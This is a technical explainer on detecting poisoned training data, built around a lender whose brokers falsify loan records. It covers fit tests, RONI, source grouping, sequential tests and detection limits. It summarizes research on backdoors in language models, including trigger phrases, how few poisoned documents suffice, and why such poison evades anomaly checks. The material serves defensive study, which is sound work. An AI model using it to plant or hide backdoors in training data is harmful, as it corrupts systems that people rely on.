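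A low log-loss can be suspicious. Suppose, for simplicity, that the model gives every applicant a 5% risk. A clean batch with 500 defaults has a log-loss of 0.199. If the insider marks 100 of those defaults as repaid, the log-loss falls to 0.169, more than four standard deviations below normal. The poisoned batch fits the model better than a clean one, so a check that flags only poor fits will miss it.

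Opposite errors can also cancel in the average. Suppose a more detailed model gives low earners with large loans a 30% risk of default. After the broker's 100 income swaps, the batch contains 105 such loans, and the model predicts about 32 defaults among them. Most of these borrowers actually earn well, so perhaps only 5 default. The shortfall of 27 is little more than one standard deviation for the monthly total but nearly six for this group. The lender should therefore sort the loans into bands by predicted risk and compare predicted and actual defaults in each band.

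A language model assigns a probability p to each successive word, or part of a word, in a text, given the words before it. The log-loss is the average of −ln p over the text. A garbled document or one in an unexpected language has a high log-loss, but a short insertion hardly affects the average. Suppose the lender trains a language model on 1,000 letters of 500 words each, with an average log-loss of 3. An attacker adds an odd ten-word phrase, with a log-loss of 12 per word, to ten of the letters. The batch average rises by less than 0.002. Scoring every run of ten words separately would make the phrase stand out, but unusual names and addresses would stand out too.

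Fluent poisoned data may not stand out at any scale. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* includes loss-based filtering among its six defences and explains that most such defences expect poisoned data to look abnormal in some way. The poisoned files in the paper's attack are valid programs and resemble normal ones in the features that malware detectors use.

### Reject on Negative Impact

Measures of fit detect surprising records, but these may be harmless, and the measures can miss harmful records that fit the model well. The second approach therefore measures how the new data change a model.

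Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) proposed an early version of this approach, Reject on Negative Impact (RONI), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. They studied SpamBayes, a filter that learns how strongly each word indicates spam. In their *dictionary attack*, an attacker sends spam containing all 98,568 words of an English dictionary. After training on these messages, the filter treats ordinary words as signs of spam and blocks legitimate mail. When the attacker controlled 1% of the training messages, a version using 90,000 words from Usenet discussions made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate messages.

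RONI tests each new message before the filter trains on it:

1. Draw 20 training messages and 50 test messages from the existing pool.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new one.
3. Compare how many test messages the two filters misclassify.
4. Repeat with five draws, and reject the new message if it does significant harm on average.

Nelson and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments on 120 ordinary spam messages and seven variants of the dictionary attack, with 15 repetitions of each. Half of the messages were spam, so about 25 of the 50 test messages were legitimate. Each attack message reduced the number of correctly classified legitimate messages by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A threshold between these two values caught every attack message and flagged no ordinary spam.

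The tiny training set is essential because one message added to 20 can change the filter noticeably, but its effect would disappear among 10,000. The attack is also unusually easy to detect, since a single message alters the scores of almost every word. When attack messages made up 2% of the mailbox, the dictionary version of the attack contained about seven times as many words as all the original messages combined. Comparing the lengths of new and older messages would have exposed it without training any filters.

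RONI failed against what Nelson and colleagues call a *focused attack*. The attacker tries to make the filter block one future message, such as a competitor's bid, by sending spam containing words the bid is likely to include. The attack changed the classification of 60% of the 20 targets when it used 300 messages and guessed only 30% of the target's words correctly. RONI could not distinguish the attack messages from ordinary spam, because they cause the filter to misclassify a message that is not yet in the test set.

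### Testing records by source

RONI would be a poor fit for the lender. It needs at least five small models for each of the 10,000 records, and one false income has far less effect than a message containing a dictionary. The lender could test all of a broker's records together instead.

Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, group records by *provenance*, the source of each record, such as a sensor or a user account. Their method trains one model on all the untrusted data and another on the same data minus one group. If the second model is more accurate on trusted data, the method discards the group. It repeats this for each group. The method assumes that an attacker can falsify a record but not its origin, and controls only some of the sources. With 100 brokers, the lender would need roughly 100 comparisons.

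Baracaldo and colleagues compared their method with a later version of RONI that uses trusted data to calibrate its threshold. The simulations used two types of data point and about ten devices, each of which supplied the same number of points. Compromised devices supplied only poisoned points. The table shows the final model's accuracy with 50 points per device.

| Compromised devices | No poison in training | No defence | Grouping by source | Calibrated RONI |
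|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.1% | 85.8% | 83.4% | 89.0% |
| 20% | 93.0% | 62.1% | 72.8% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 92.6% | 50.2% | 73.0% | 50.6% |
| 50% | 92.5% | 50.0% | 83.3% | 50.0% |
| 70% | 91.4% | 50.0% | 56.3% | 50.0% |

Grouping helped most when many devices were compromised. With 10% compromised, it did worse than no defence. A false alarm removes all of an honest device's data from training, and the method discards a group if accuracy improves at all without that group, which can easily happen by chance.

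The amount of trusted data also mattered. In another experiment with 1,000 points, 200 of them poisoned, the method needed at least 120 trusted points to do better than no defence, and its detection was nearly perfect with 280. The lender has far more trusted data than that, but poisoned points are likely to make up a much smaller share of its data.

*Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments*, a follow-up by the same researchers, adds a threshold. The owner repeatedly adds a clean group from the trusted data and records how much accuracy changes. In the experiments, the method discarded a group only if its effect exceeded the average for clean groups by more than one standard deviation. If the effects follow a bell curve, about 16% of clean groups will exceed that threshold, so the lender would lose the records of about 16 honest brokers a month. The lender would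 need to raise the threshold or send flagged brokers' records to an auditor instead of discarding them.

When the data come from many sources, removing one may hardly change the model. The follow-up therefore suggests drawing 10 to 20 groups at random, training with and without the group being tested, and repeating this several times. RONI similarly uses small training sets.

Both papers also describe a version for owners with no trusted data. It splits each source's records between training and evaluation sets, then tests a source by removing its records from both sets. In one simulation, removing the poison from only the training data lowered measured accuracy from 82% to 78%, because the evaluation data still contained poison that matched the corrupted model's predictions. Removing it from both sets raised accuracy to 93%.

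Two colluding sources can still defeat this version. In a simulation in the follow-up, source A supplied poison that shifted the model, while source B supplied records that only the shifted model classified "correctly". Removing A lowered accuracy from 89% to 78%, so A appeared honest. The paper recommends retesting all sources whenever the method finds a bad one. In an experiment with handwritten digits, the version without trusted data improved the model only when less than 25% of the data was poisoned.

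Even a clean test set can lead a lender to reject good data if it is old. If interest rates change, training on unpoisoned new loans will make the model fit the old loans less well. A lender that compares the model's performance on the old loans with and without the new batch would then reject the data it needs for retraining.

### Estimating the effect without retraining

Mohus and colleagues still listed RONI among the known defences in 2025, but its repeated retraining is impractical for large models. Researchers now often use *influence functions*, which estimate how a model's output would change if a training record were added or removed. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) explains that the method calculates the effect of giving one record slightly more weight, which avoids retraining the model. The lender could train one model, then use influence functions to estimate how much each new record raises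 or lowers the model's loss on trusted loans.

*IF-GUIDE* uses influence functions to find the training text that contributes most to a language model's toxic output, then suppresses that text's effect during training. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) uses influence to find poisoned examples in the training data for models that summarize text. It also checks the finished model separately and flags it if a score exceeds a threshold set using clean models.

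Estimates for single records can miss the combined effect of a group. Li and colleagues tested TraceGuard, their filter for captioned images, by removing groups of examples and retraining the model three times with different random seeds. The BadCLIP++ attack still succeeded more than 87% of the time after control removals, compared with 88.67% when they removed nothing. They conclude that a filter can find groups of examples whose removal disrupts an attack, even if the filter's features don't rank individual examples by influence.

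Li and colleagues could measure the attack's success because they knew the trigger. *IF-GUIDE* starts from a known kind of bad output. An owner checking a new batch usually knows neither the trigger nor the kind of bad output to look for.

### Why backdoors and targeted poison change little

A backdoor shows only when the trigger is present, so the fit of a vetted model and the with-and-without comparison both tend to miss it. When the dishonest broker changes the amounts of 100 repaid loans to end in 77, the lender's vetted model hardly changes its predictions, because it has not learned to treat $17,077 differently from $17,050. The recorded outcomes are also true, so log-loss and the residuals stay almost the same. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes the same problem for clean-label and stealthy backdoor attacks in general, where poisoned samples look statistically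 harmless and evade standard anomaly detectors.

Comparing models trained with and without the batch does little better. Suppose one reference loan in 1,000 ends in 77, and the poisoned model treats all of these loans as safe. Only 5% of them defaulted, so the model makes at most 5 additional errors per 100,000 reference loans. Changing the random seed between training runs could easily make a larger difference. An attack that targets one future applicant might cause no errors on the reference loans at all, which is also why RONI missed the focused attack on spam filters.

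The lender can look for a trigger directly by changing the test inputs. It could take trusted loans, give each amount every possible pair of final digits, and compare the predicted risks. A model with this backdoor would predict a noticeably lower risk for loan amounts ending in 77 than for the others. But the lender would have to suspect the final digits already, and the trigger could equally be a particular combination of income and years in the job.

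## From test results to a decision on the batch

The lender has to decide how unusual a test result must be to stop a batch. It also has to decide what to do with a stopped batch, because most alarms will be false if poisoning is rare.

### Setting thresholds from past clean batches

The p-value of 0.006 for 560 defaults is valid only if the true default rate is exactly 5% in every clean month, so that counts vary only by chance. In practice, the rate itself changes from month to month, for example when a factory closes or a broker's advertising attracts a different kind of client. Statisticians call this extra variation *overdispersion*.

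Suppose the number of defaults in the lender's clean months has a standard deviation of 40, not the textbook 22. A threshold of 0.01 flags any month that is more than 56 defaults from the expected 500. That is 2.6 standard deviations using the textbook figure but only 1.4 using the real one, so the lender would flag about 16% of clean months, or two a year.

Larger batches make this worse. Sampling chance shrinks as the number of loans grows, but the real differences between months stay the same:

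| Loans per month | Textbook standard deviation of default rate | Actual standard deviation | Clean months flagged at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.69 points | 0.77 points | 2% |
| 10,000 | 0.22 points | 0.40 points | 16% |
| 100,000 | 0.07 points | 0.34 points | 60% |

Hospital statistics have the same problem. *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* compares 41 institutions. Several looked like outliers until the analysis allowed for overdispersion. With that adjustment, there was one alert, and one hospital did better than expected.

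A simple correction is to widen the limits by the amount of extra variation. *Using the Laney p' Control Chart for Monitoring COVID-19 Cases in Jordan* gives the formula

limits = p̄ ± 3 × σₚ × σ_z

where p̄ is the average rate and σₚ is the textbook standard deviation. To find σ_z, the lender expresses each past month's deviation in textbook standard deviations, averages the absolute differences between consecutive months, and divides by 1.128. If only sampling chance is at work, σ_z is about 1. For the lender it is about 1.8, so the limits are 380 and 620 defaults instead of 435 and 565.

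MMD has no such formula, but the lender can calculate it for every past clean month and flag a new batch if its MMD is higher than all of them. If clean months are interchangeable, 60 past months give a false alarm rate of 1 in 61. A 1% rate requires 99 months, or more than eight years of data.

With a shorter history, the lender has to assume something about how clean months vary. *Auto-Validate by-History* (Tu, He and colleagues, 2023) describes a system for checking data pipelines at Microsoft. The system calculates the average and standard deviation σ of a measure over past runs. Limits set β above and below the average have a false alarm rate of at most (σ/β)², whatever the shape of the distribution. These limits are too wide for the lender, because guaranteeing a rate of 1% would put them at 100 and 900 defaults. For counts and averages, Tu and colleagues assume a bell curve, which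 narrows the limits to 397 and 603. A few dozen months are too few to show whether the bell curve holds that far from the average.

The past months must also be comparable with the new one. Shankar and colleagues found that false alarms often come from expected patterns, such as differences between weekdays and weekends, so they compare each day's summary with the summaries of many individual past days. The lender could compare December with earlier Decembers, though it would have only one per year.

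Calibration mistakes can make a working detector unusable. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) tests defences that screen documents before a language model uses them to answer questions. In an earlier run, one detector had too few clean documents to calibrate on, and its threshold came from a slightly different version of the calculation than the one in use. It flagged 94.5% of clean medical documents, which fell to 3.5% after the correction.

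### Many tests on one batch

If the lender runs 100 independent tests on a clean batch at a threshold of 5%, the probability of at least one alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests. Testing every pair of 100 columns takes 4,950 tests, so for an overall false alarm rate of 5%, the correction sets the threshold for each pair at 0.05/4,950, or about 0.00001.

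Using a very small p-value threshold reduces sensitivity less than one might expect. For two unrelated columns in a batch of 10,000 rows, lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.00001 raises the smallest shift in correlation that is flagged from about 0.020 to about 0.044.

The Bonferroni correction works even if the tests are related, but it is then stricter than necessary. The lender can avoid this by recording the smallest p-value among all 4,950 pairs in each past clean month and flagging a new batch if its smallest p-value is lower than all of those. It should first adjust each test for that pair's usual variation, or the least stable pair will set the threshold for all the others.

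The lender can use different thresholds for different tests. Tu and colleagues limit the sum of the false alarm rates, then choose a set of checks that stays within that limit. They insert ten common kinds of data error into past data, in 60 variations, and repeatedly add the check that catches the most additional errors relative to its false alarm rate. The lender could do the same with simulated income swaps and falsified outcomes.

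Another approach is to control the *false discovery rate*, the average share of flagged items that are false alarms. Suppose the lender tests each of its 100 brokers for a change. Benjamini and Hochberg's 1995 method ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives the k-th one a limit of k × 0.05/100. It then flags the broker with the last p-value that is within its limit, along with every broker ranked earlier.

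| Broker | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| B | 0.0004 | 0.0005 | 0.0010 |
| C | 0.0012 | 0.0005 | 0.0015 |
| D | 0.0019 | 0.0005 | 0.0020 |
| E | 0.0120 | 0.0005 | 0.0025 |

If the p-values for the other 95 brokers are all above their limits, Bonferroni flags A and B, while Benjamini–Hochberg flags A, B, C and D. In a clean batch every flag is false, so controlling the false discovery rate at 5% also keeps the probability of any flag at 5%, provided the tests are independent. The choice of method therefore matters little when the lender is deciding whether to stop a batch. Benjamini–Hochberg is more useful for deciding which brokers to audit once something has changed.

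### Testing every month

Even a single test produces false alarms if the lender repeats it often enough. At a threshold of 0.01, a monthly test has a 45% chance of at least one false alarm in five years. Statisticians often evaluate repeated tests by their *average run length*, which the statistics company SAS defines as the expected number of samples before an alarm. It should be long when nothing has changed and short when something has. For the lender's monthly test on clean data, it is 100 months.

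Separate monthly tests can miss a small change that persists. The *cumulative sum* rule, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up the evidence:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

Here zₜ is the month's excess over the expected value, in standard deviations, and S starts at 0. The rule subtracts an allowance k each month so that ordinary variation doesn't build up, and raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h. In *Statistical Process Control*, Bourazas (2026) recommends setting k to half the shift the user wants to detect, with 0.5 as a common default.

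Suppose an insider falsely marks about 40 repaid loans as defaults every month, which is one real standard deviation, and the lender uses k = 0.5 and h = 4.

| Month | Defaults | z | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 545 | 1.125 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 520 | 0.500 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 560 | 1.500 | 1.625 |
| 4 | 535 | 0.875 | 2.000 |
| 5 | 550 | 1.250 | 2.750 |
| 6 | 530 | 0.750 | 3.000 |
| 7 | 555 | 1.375 | 3.875 |
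| 8 | 540 | 1.000 | 4.375 |

No month is more than 1.5 standard deviations above average, but the rule raises an alarm in month 8, which is typical for a shift of this size. If z follows a bell curve and months are independent, clean data produce a false alarm about once in 336 months. A test that checks each month separately, with the same false alarm rate, would take about 25 months to detect the shift. For a shift of three standard deviations, the single-month test is slightly faster, so the lender could use both.

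This sum detects only increases. To catch an insider who hides defaults, the lender needs a second sum that uses −zₜ, which doubles the number of false alarms. The lender has already trained on seven poisoned batches when the alarm sounds, so it needs to be able to remove them and retrain. A slow natural rise in defaults would trigger the same alarm.

### Tests that allow repeated looks

The lender might instead combine all the loans since January and test the growing set every month. An ordinary p-value is valid for only one test. If the lender keeps testing, the p-value will eventually fall below any fixed threshold by chance, even if the data are clean.

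*Testing by betting* avoids this. The lender starts with an imaginary $1 and each month bets half its money that defaults will be above their usual median. A win multiplies its money by 1.5, and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. In clean data both results are equally likely, so on average the lender neither gains nor loses. By Ville's inequality, the probability that its money ever reaches $1/α is then at most α. If the lender raises an alarm at $100, the probability of a false alarm is at most 1% over the whole life of the system, however often the lender checks.

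This guarantee slows detection. After the eight months in the table, all with more than 500 defaults, the lender would have $25.63. It would need twelve winning months in a row from the start to reach $100. A bet that accounted for the size of each excess could grow faster.

A lender that starts betting long before an attack also loses money while it waits. After 24 clean months with 12 wins and 12 losses, it has 3 cents left. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) describes starting a new bet with a fresh $1 at every step, so that some bets begin close to the change. If the lender raises an alarm when the bets together reach $100, the average time to a false alarm (the average run length) is guaranteed to be at least 100 months. This is a weaker guarantee than a 1% limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

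Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, use betting to compare single records with a fixed reference. The n reference values divide the number line into n + 1 intervals. If nothing has changed, the probability that the next record falls into interval j is

(1 + Nⱼ) / (n + t)

where t is the position of the next record in the sequence and Nⱼ is the number of earlier new records in that interval. An interval that has already received many records is probably a likely one, so the formula gives it a higher probability. The test bets against these probabilities. One version bets that values have moved up or down, and another that they have become more or less spread out.

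Averaging the wealth of several such bets preserves the guarantee, so the lender could bet on many kinds of change without a Bonferroni correction. With two equally weighted bets, the average is at least half the wealth of the better bet. In simulations with 1,000 reference values, the bet on direction almost never detected a symmetric change in spread, while the average of the two bets almost always did.

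Kuang and Xia also prove that a small reference limits how often any test of this kind can detect a change, even with unlimited new data. The lender's reference is large enough that this matters little. A bigger problem is that their null hypothesis allows no natural variation between months, so a sensitive enough test would eventually raise an alarm over the lender's ordinary monthly variation.

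The lender could loosen that hypothesis in two ways. First, it could compare each batch with loans it had audited in the same month. *Sequential Predictive Two-Sample and Independence Testing* (2023) describes tests that remain valid while the distribution drifts, but they need new data from both sources at every step. Second, the lender could test whether the default rate has passed an acceptable level, such as 5.5%. *Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections* (2026) notes that monitoring of models in use often takes this form. However, an attacker could then raise the rate to just under that level without triggering an alarm.

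### How often an alarm means poison

Suppose that 1 batch in 200 is poisoned, and that the check has a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%. Out of 2,000 batches:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Clean | 99.5 | 1,890.5 | 1,990 |

Only 8 of the 107.5 flagged batches, or about 7%, are poisoned. The alarm raises the probability of poisoning from 0.5% to 7%, but the lender would usually be wrong to accuse anyone on that basis. If 1 batch in 20 were poisoned, about 46% of flagged batches would be poisoned. Nobody knows the true share of poisoned batches for a particular lender, so any such percentage is a rough guide.

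A second check on the flagged batches helps if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. If it had the same two rates, it would flag 6.4 of the 8 poisoned batches and about 5 of the clean ones, so 56% of the batches that failed both checks would be poisoned. Two statistical tests on the same loans are rarely independent, because a real change in customers can trigger both. Comparing incomes with tax returns is closer to an independent check.

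### Reject, remove, review or train a trial model

If the lender rejected every flagged batch, it would discard about 12 clean batches for each poisoned one it stopped. That makes sense only if training on a poisoned batch does more than 12 times as much harm as losing a clean one. Shankar and colleagues warn that models quickly become stale when false alarms block retraining. The clean batches a check rejects are the most unusual ones, so they may include the loans most useful for retraining when conditions change.

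Removing only the bad records would lose less data, but an alarm about the whole batch doesn't identify them. If the lender finds 560 defaults where it expects 500, it can't tell which 60 are extra, or whether any are false. The income swaps are easier to trace, since about 100 of the 105 low earners with large loans have false incomes. But each swap also gave a poorly paid client a high income, and those 100 records are hidden among 7,105 ordinary ones. Deleting all 105 suspicious loans would leave half of the false records and remove the few genuine examples of a rare kind of loan.

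Methods that rank individual records narrow the search for poison but don't find all of it. *f-INE* (2025) ranks training examples by their estimated influence on a model's answers. In a test with instructions that biased a language model against Joe Biden, more than 60% of the poisoned examples were in the top fifth of the ranking, compared with 44% for an earlier method. The ranking used test questions about Biden, but a defender may not know an attack's target. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020) similarly found that filters easily remove some poison, but catching most of it requires inspecting large portions of the data.

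The lender could also train a trial model on the batch without using it for real decisions. AWS's *MLSEC04-BP03 Protect against data poisoning threats*, security guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends comparing each new model with earlier versions on the same test data and looking for worse results in specific areas, which for the lender could be individual brokers or income groups. The test data should come from the trusted reference. The pipelines that Shankar and colleagues describe use part of the latest data as the test set, so poison could be in both the training and test data.

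A bad trial result is a good reason to keep the batch out, but a good result is only weak evidence that the batch is clean. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) tested two versions of RONI, which rejects records based on their effect on a trial model, and both missed most of the attack records that had a small negative impact. A backdoor may have no measurable effect on the trial.

Holding the batch for review is usually the best first response, because the lender can still admit it later. Meanwhile, the existing model stays in use and becomes slightly more out of date. The auditors can start with the combination or broker that caused the alarm. If they checked ten of the 105 low earners with large loans, they would expect to find nine or ten false incomes, whereas ten loans chosen at random from the batch would probably include none. If the false records all came from one broker, the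 lender could reject that broker's loans and admit the rest.

Review works only if the staff take alarms seriously. Shankar and colleagues report that engineers at the company abandoned an earlier validation tool because they had to tune its alarm thresholds by hand. The lender can estimate the review workload by running all its tests on past clean months and counting the alarms.

Some poisoned batches will pass every check, so the lender also needs a way to undo the decision to accept a batch. The AWS guidance recommends keeping versions of the training data and the models, so that the owner can return to a known good model. The lender should also record which batches and which brokers' loans went into each version. If an audit later exposes a dishonest broker, the lender can remove that broker's loans from every month's data and retrain.

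## How little poison a comparison can detect

Some poisoned batches pass every comparison with the reference because the poison changes them less than random sampling variation does. The amount of poison that can go undetected this way depends mainly on batch size and on how much the poisoned records differ from clean ones.

### A batch as a mixture

Let P be the distribution of clean records and Q the distribution of poisoned ones. If the poisoned share is ε, each record in the batch comes from the mixture

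(1 − ε)P + εQ

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, describe poisoned training text in the same way.

The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event, such as an income under $30,000. For any event A, the mixture and the clean distribution differ by

(1 − ε)P(A) + εQ(A) − P(A) = ε × (Q(A) − P(A))

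Two probabilities differ by at most 1, so the total variation distance is at most ε. If 1% of the batch is poisoned, the expected share of any category of loan can differ from normal by at most one percentage point. The limit also applies when an attacker picks which records to alter, because the other records don't change. The broker's 100 income swaps alter 2% of the batch and reach the limit, raising the combined share of low earners with large loans and higher earners with smaller loans from 70.1% of records to 72.1%.

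The same subtraction works for the average of any function. The gap between the mixture's average and the clean average is ε times the gap between Q's average and P's. MMD is the largest such gap in a family of functions, so the MMD between the mixture and P is ε times the MMD between Q and P. Tests usually use MMD², which is multiplied by ε². In the earlier example, 500 incomes moved from the highest band to the lowest, and MMD² was 0.005. If only 100 incomes had moved, a fifth as many, MMD² would have been 0.0002, which is 25 times smaller.

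There is also a limit that applies to every possible test. Suppose each of n independent records is poisoned with probability ε. With probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, all of them are clean by luck, and no test can tell that batch from an ordinary clean one. A test with a false alarm rate of α passes such a batch with probability 1 − α, so

miss rate ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ × (1 − α)

Adding α to both sides gives

α + miss rate ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ ≥ 1 − nε

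If a test ignores the data and flags batches at random, its false-alarm rate and miss rate add up to exactly 1. If a batch contains 0.1 poisoned records on average, no test can get that sum below 0.9. The bound no longer rules anything out once the average exceeds one poisoned record, and a batch of 10,000 records with 1% poison contains 100. In principle, a test could detect a handful of poisoned records if every one of them had a feature that clean records never have. A test that averages over the whole batch needs far more poison.

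### Why averages need so much poison

Suppose clean incomes have a standard deviation of σ, and the poisoned ones are higher by Δ on average. The batch's average income then rises by εΔ. By chance alone, the average of n records varies with a standard deviation of σ/√n, so the rise measured in standard deviations is

z = εΔ / (σ/√n) = εΔ√n / σ

If the batch contains k poisoned records, ε is k/n, and the formula becomes

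z = kΔ / (σ√n)

The table assumes that Δ equals σ. If incomes have a standard deviation of $35,000, for example, the broker adds $35,000 to each one he falsifies. The last column gives the detection rate at the lender's threshold of 0.01.

| Records in the batch | Poisoned records | Poisoned share | z | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 1 | 6% |
| 10,000 | 250 | 2.5% | 2.5 | 47% |
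| 10,000 | 500 | 5% | 5 | 99% |
| 100,000 | 250 | 0.25% | 0.79 | 4% |
| 1,000,000 | 250 | 0.025% | 0.25 | 1.2% |

A larger batch makes a fixed share of poison easier to detect, because z grows as √n, but makes a fixed number of poisoned records harder to detect, because z then falls as 1/√n. With 250 poisoned records in a million, the check flags the batch hardly more often than it would a clean one. Poison is even harder to detect in real batches, since the natural variation between months doesn't shrink as the batch grows.

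In an early study of backdoors, *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), Chen and colleagues planted backdoors in face-recognition models with only about 50 poisoned images. Counting the images under each label is a poor way to detect so few, because 50 more pictures of one person don't stand out in a large collection.

### How many poisoned records an attack needs

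In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch to test whether an attacker always needs to poison the same share of the data. If that were true, large training sets would be relatively safe, because the attacker would have to produce a lot of poison, which would be easy to detect.

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so the largest model trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes on about 10 and about 40 tokens per parameter. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data and repeated each combination with three random seeds. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by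 a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The attacker's aim was to make the model produce gibberish whenever it saw the trigger.

The measure of success was the rise in *perplexity*, the exponential of the log-loss, when the trigger was added to a prompt. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was clearly damaged. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens and 0.0035% of the smallest model's.

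They also varied the share of poisoned data directly, from 0.1% to 5%, while continuing the training of an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters. The poisoned documents switched from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, although the attack needed more of them when they were packed densely into the same training steps. When they fine-tuned a finished model to obey harmful requests containing a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference.

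These results cover a narrow set of simple backdoors, and 250 documents is not a universal threshold. Souly and colleagues tested only three document counts in the main experiment, so the number needed could have varied between 100 and 250. Further training on clean data weakened the German backdoor, and their pretraining backdoors did not survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

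Later work found different thresholds for different behaviours. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples for a fine-tuning attack, with datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered rather than their share, but in its 161 fine-tuning runs no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750.

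Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more demanding backdoor. It had to make an agent that operates a computer run the attacker's command when it met a trigger, and it had to survive clean training after the poisoned stage. With 2,500 poisoned documents (0.0005% of the data), ten times as many as Souly and colleagues used, a model with 4 billion parameters ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on only 1.4% of prompts. At 0.1% of the data, or about 500,000 documents, the figure was 20%. Each rate comes from a single training run, and 0.01% poison did slightly worse than 0.0005%, so the smallest figures are uncertain.

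The effect of poisoning can depend on the share of examples that are poisoned, not only on their number. *Phantom Transfer* describes an attack that needs no trigger and makes a model more inclined to mention a chosen subject. The attack worked as well with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 as with 4,000 out of 10,000, which suggests that the share mattered. For general damage, Halder and colleagues found that a language model's perplexity on clean text rises approximately as a power of the poisoned share, with an exponent that depends on the model's size and how long it has trained. They did not test whether a fixed number of poisoned examples would do the same damage in a larger dataset.

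The difference may arise because clean data contains many examples that contradict a general bias but almost none that contain a trigger, so it does little to contradict what the model learns about the trigger. If so, whole-batch tests are worst at detecting the attacks that need the fewest records. All these experiments used language models and text, so the lender can't assume that 250 false loans would be enough to poison its own model.

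A test of averages would have had almost no chance of detecting the poison in the training set of the largest model in Souly and colleagues' experiment. If documents averaged 1,000 tokens, that set contained about 260 million of them. Even if each poisoned document differed from the average by 20 standard deviations on some measure, 250 of them would give a z-score of only 0.3. Checking documents individually would still easily find one that unusual.

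### Rare features and extreme records

Counting a rare feature can be much more sensitive than comparing averages. If clean records have the feature with a small probability p, a batch of n contains about np of them, with a standard deviation of about √(np). When k poisoned records all have the feature,

z = k / √(np)

Suppose one clean loan in 1,000 is for an amount ending in 77. In a million loans, the lender expects 1,000 such amounts, with a standard deviation of about 32. If 250 poisoned loans also have amounts ending in 77, the count is nearly eight standard deviations too high. The same number of poisoned records produced a z of 0.25 in the earlier test of average income.

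Poison is even easier to detect when it has a feature that never appears in the reference data. If a feature is absent from m clean records, its true probability is below 3/m with 95% confidence, because anything more common would probably have appeared. With 3 million reference loans, that limit is one in a million. A clean batch of 10,000 loans would contain at most 0.01 loans with the feature on average, so a single one would have a p-value of about 0.01.

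Often the lender doesn't know which feature to count but expects poisoned records to be extreme in some way. A test for *sparse mixtures* looks for a small excess of extreme records instead of a shift in the average. One such test is *higher criticism*, which David Donoho and Jiashun Jin analysed in 2004, building on an idea of the statistician John Tukey. The lender uses the reference to give every new record its own p-value, which is small if the record is unusual. It then counts N(t), the number of records with p-values of t or less, and calculates

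HC = the largest value of (N(t) − nt) / √( nt(1 − t) ) over a range of small t

In a clean batch of n records, about nt have p-values of t or less. Higher criticism (HC) is the largest excess over that count across values of t, measured in standard deviations. The lender can set the alarm level by calculating HC for many clean samples.

Suppose loan amounts follow a bell curve, and a batch of a million includes 250 false amounts that follow a bell curve of the same width, centred three standard deviations higher. A test of the batch average would probably miss them, because they raise it by only 0.75 of its standard error. A test that counts extreme amounts would detect them. A clean batch has about 32 amounts more than four standard deviations above the clean average, and the false amounts add about 40, an excess of seven times the count's standard deviation. If the false amounts were centred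 only one standard deviation higher, fewer than one would pass that threshold on average, and both tests would miss the attack.

This kind of test helps only if individual poisoned records are unusual. Souly and colleagues' gibberish documents would stand out, but a loan record with a false but ordinary income would not. The test also requires accurate p-values for very unusual records, and estimating those takes an enormous reference dataset. Even then, a few typing errors could produce as many extreme amounts as an attacker would.

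### Subgroups and the cost of searching

Testing brokers separately, as described earlier, also makes concentrated poison easier to detect. If all k poisoned records belong to a group of g records, n in the formula for averages becomes g:

z = kΔ / (σ√g)

A batch of a million loans contains 250 false incomes, each too high by one standard deviation. The z-score for the whole batch is 0.25. If all the false incomes come from one broker who supplied 2,000 loans, the z-score for that broker is 5.6. If they are spread evenly over 500 brokers of that size, testing each broker doesn't help, because the typical broker has at most one false income.

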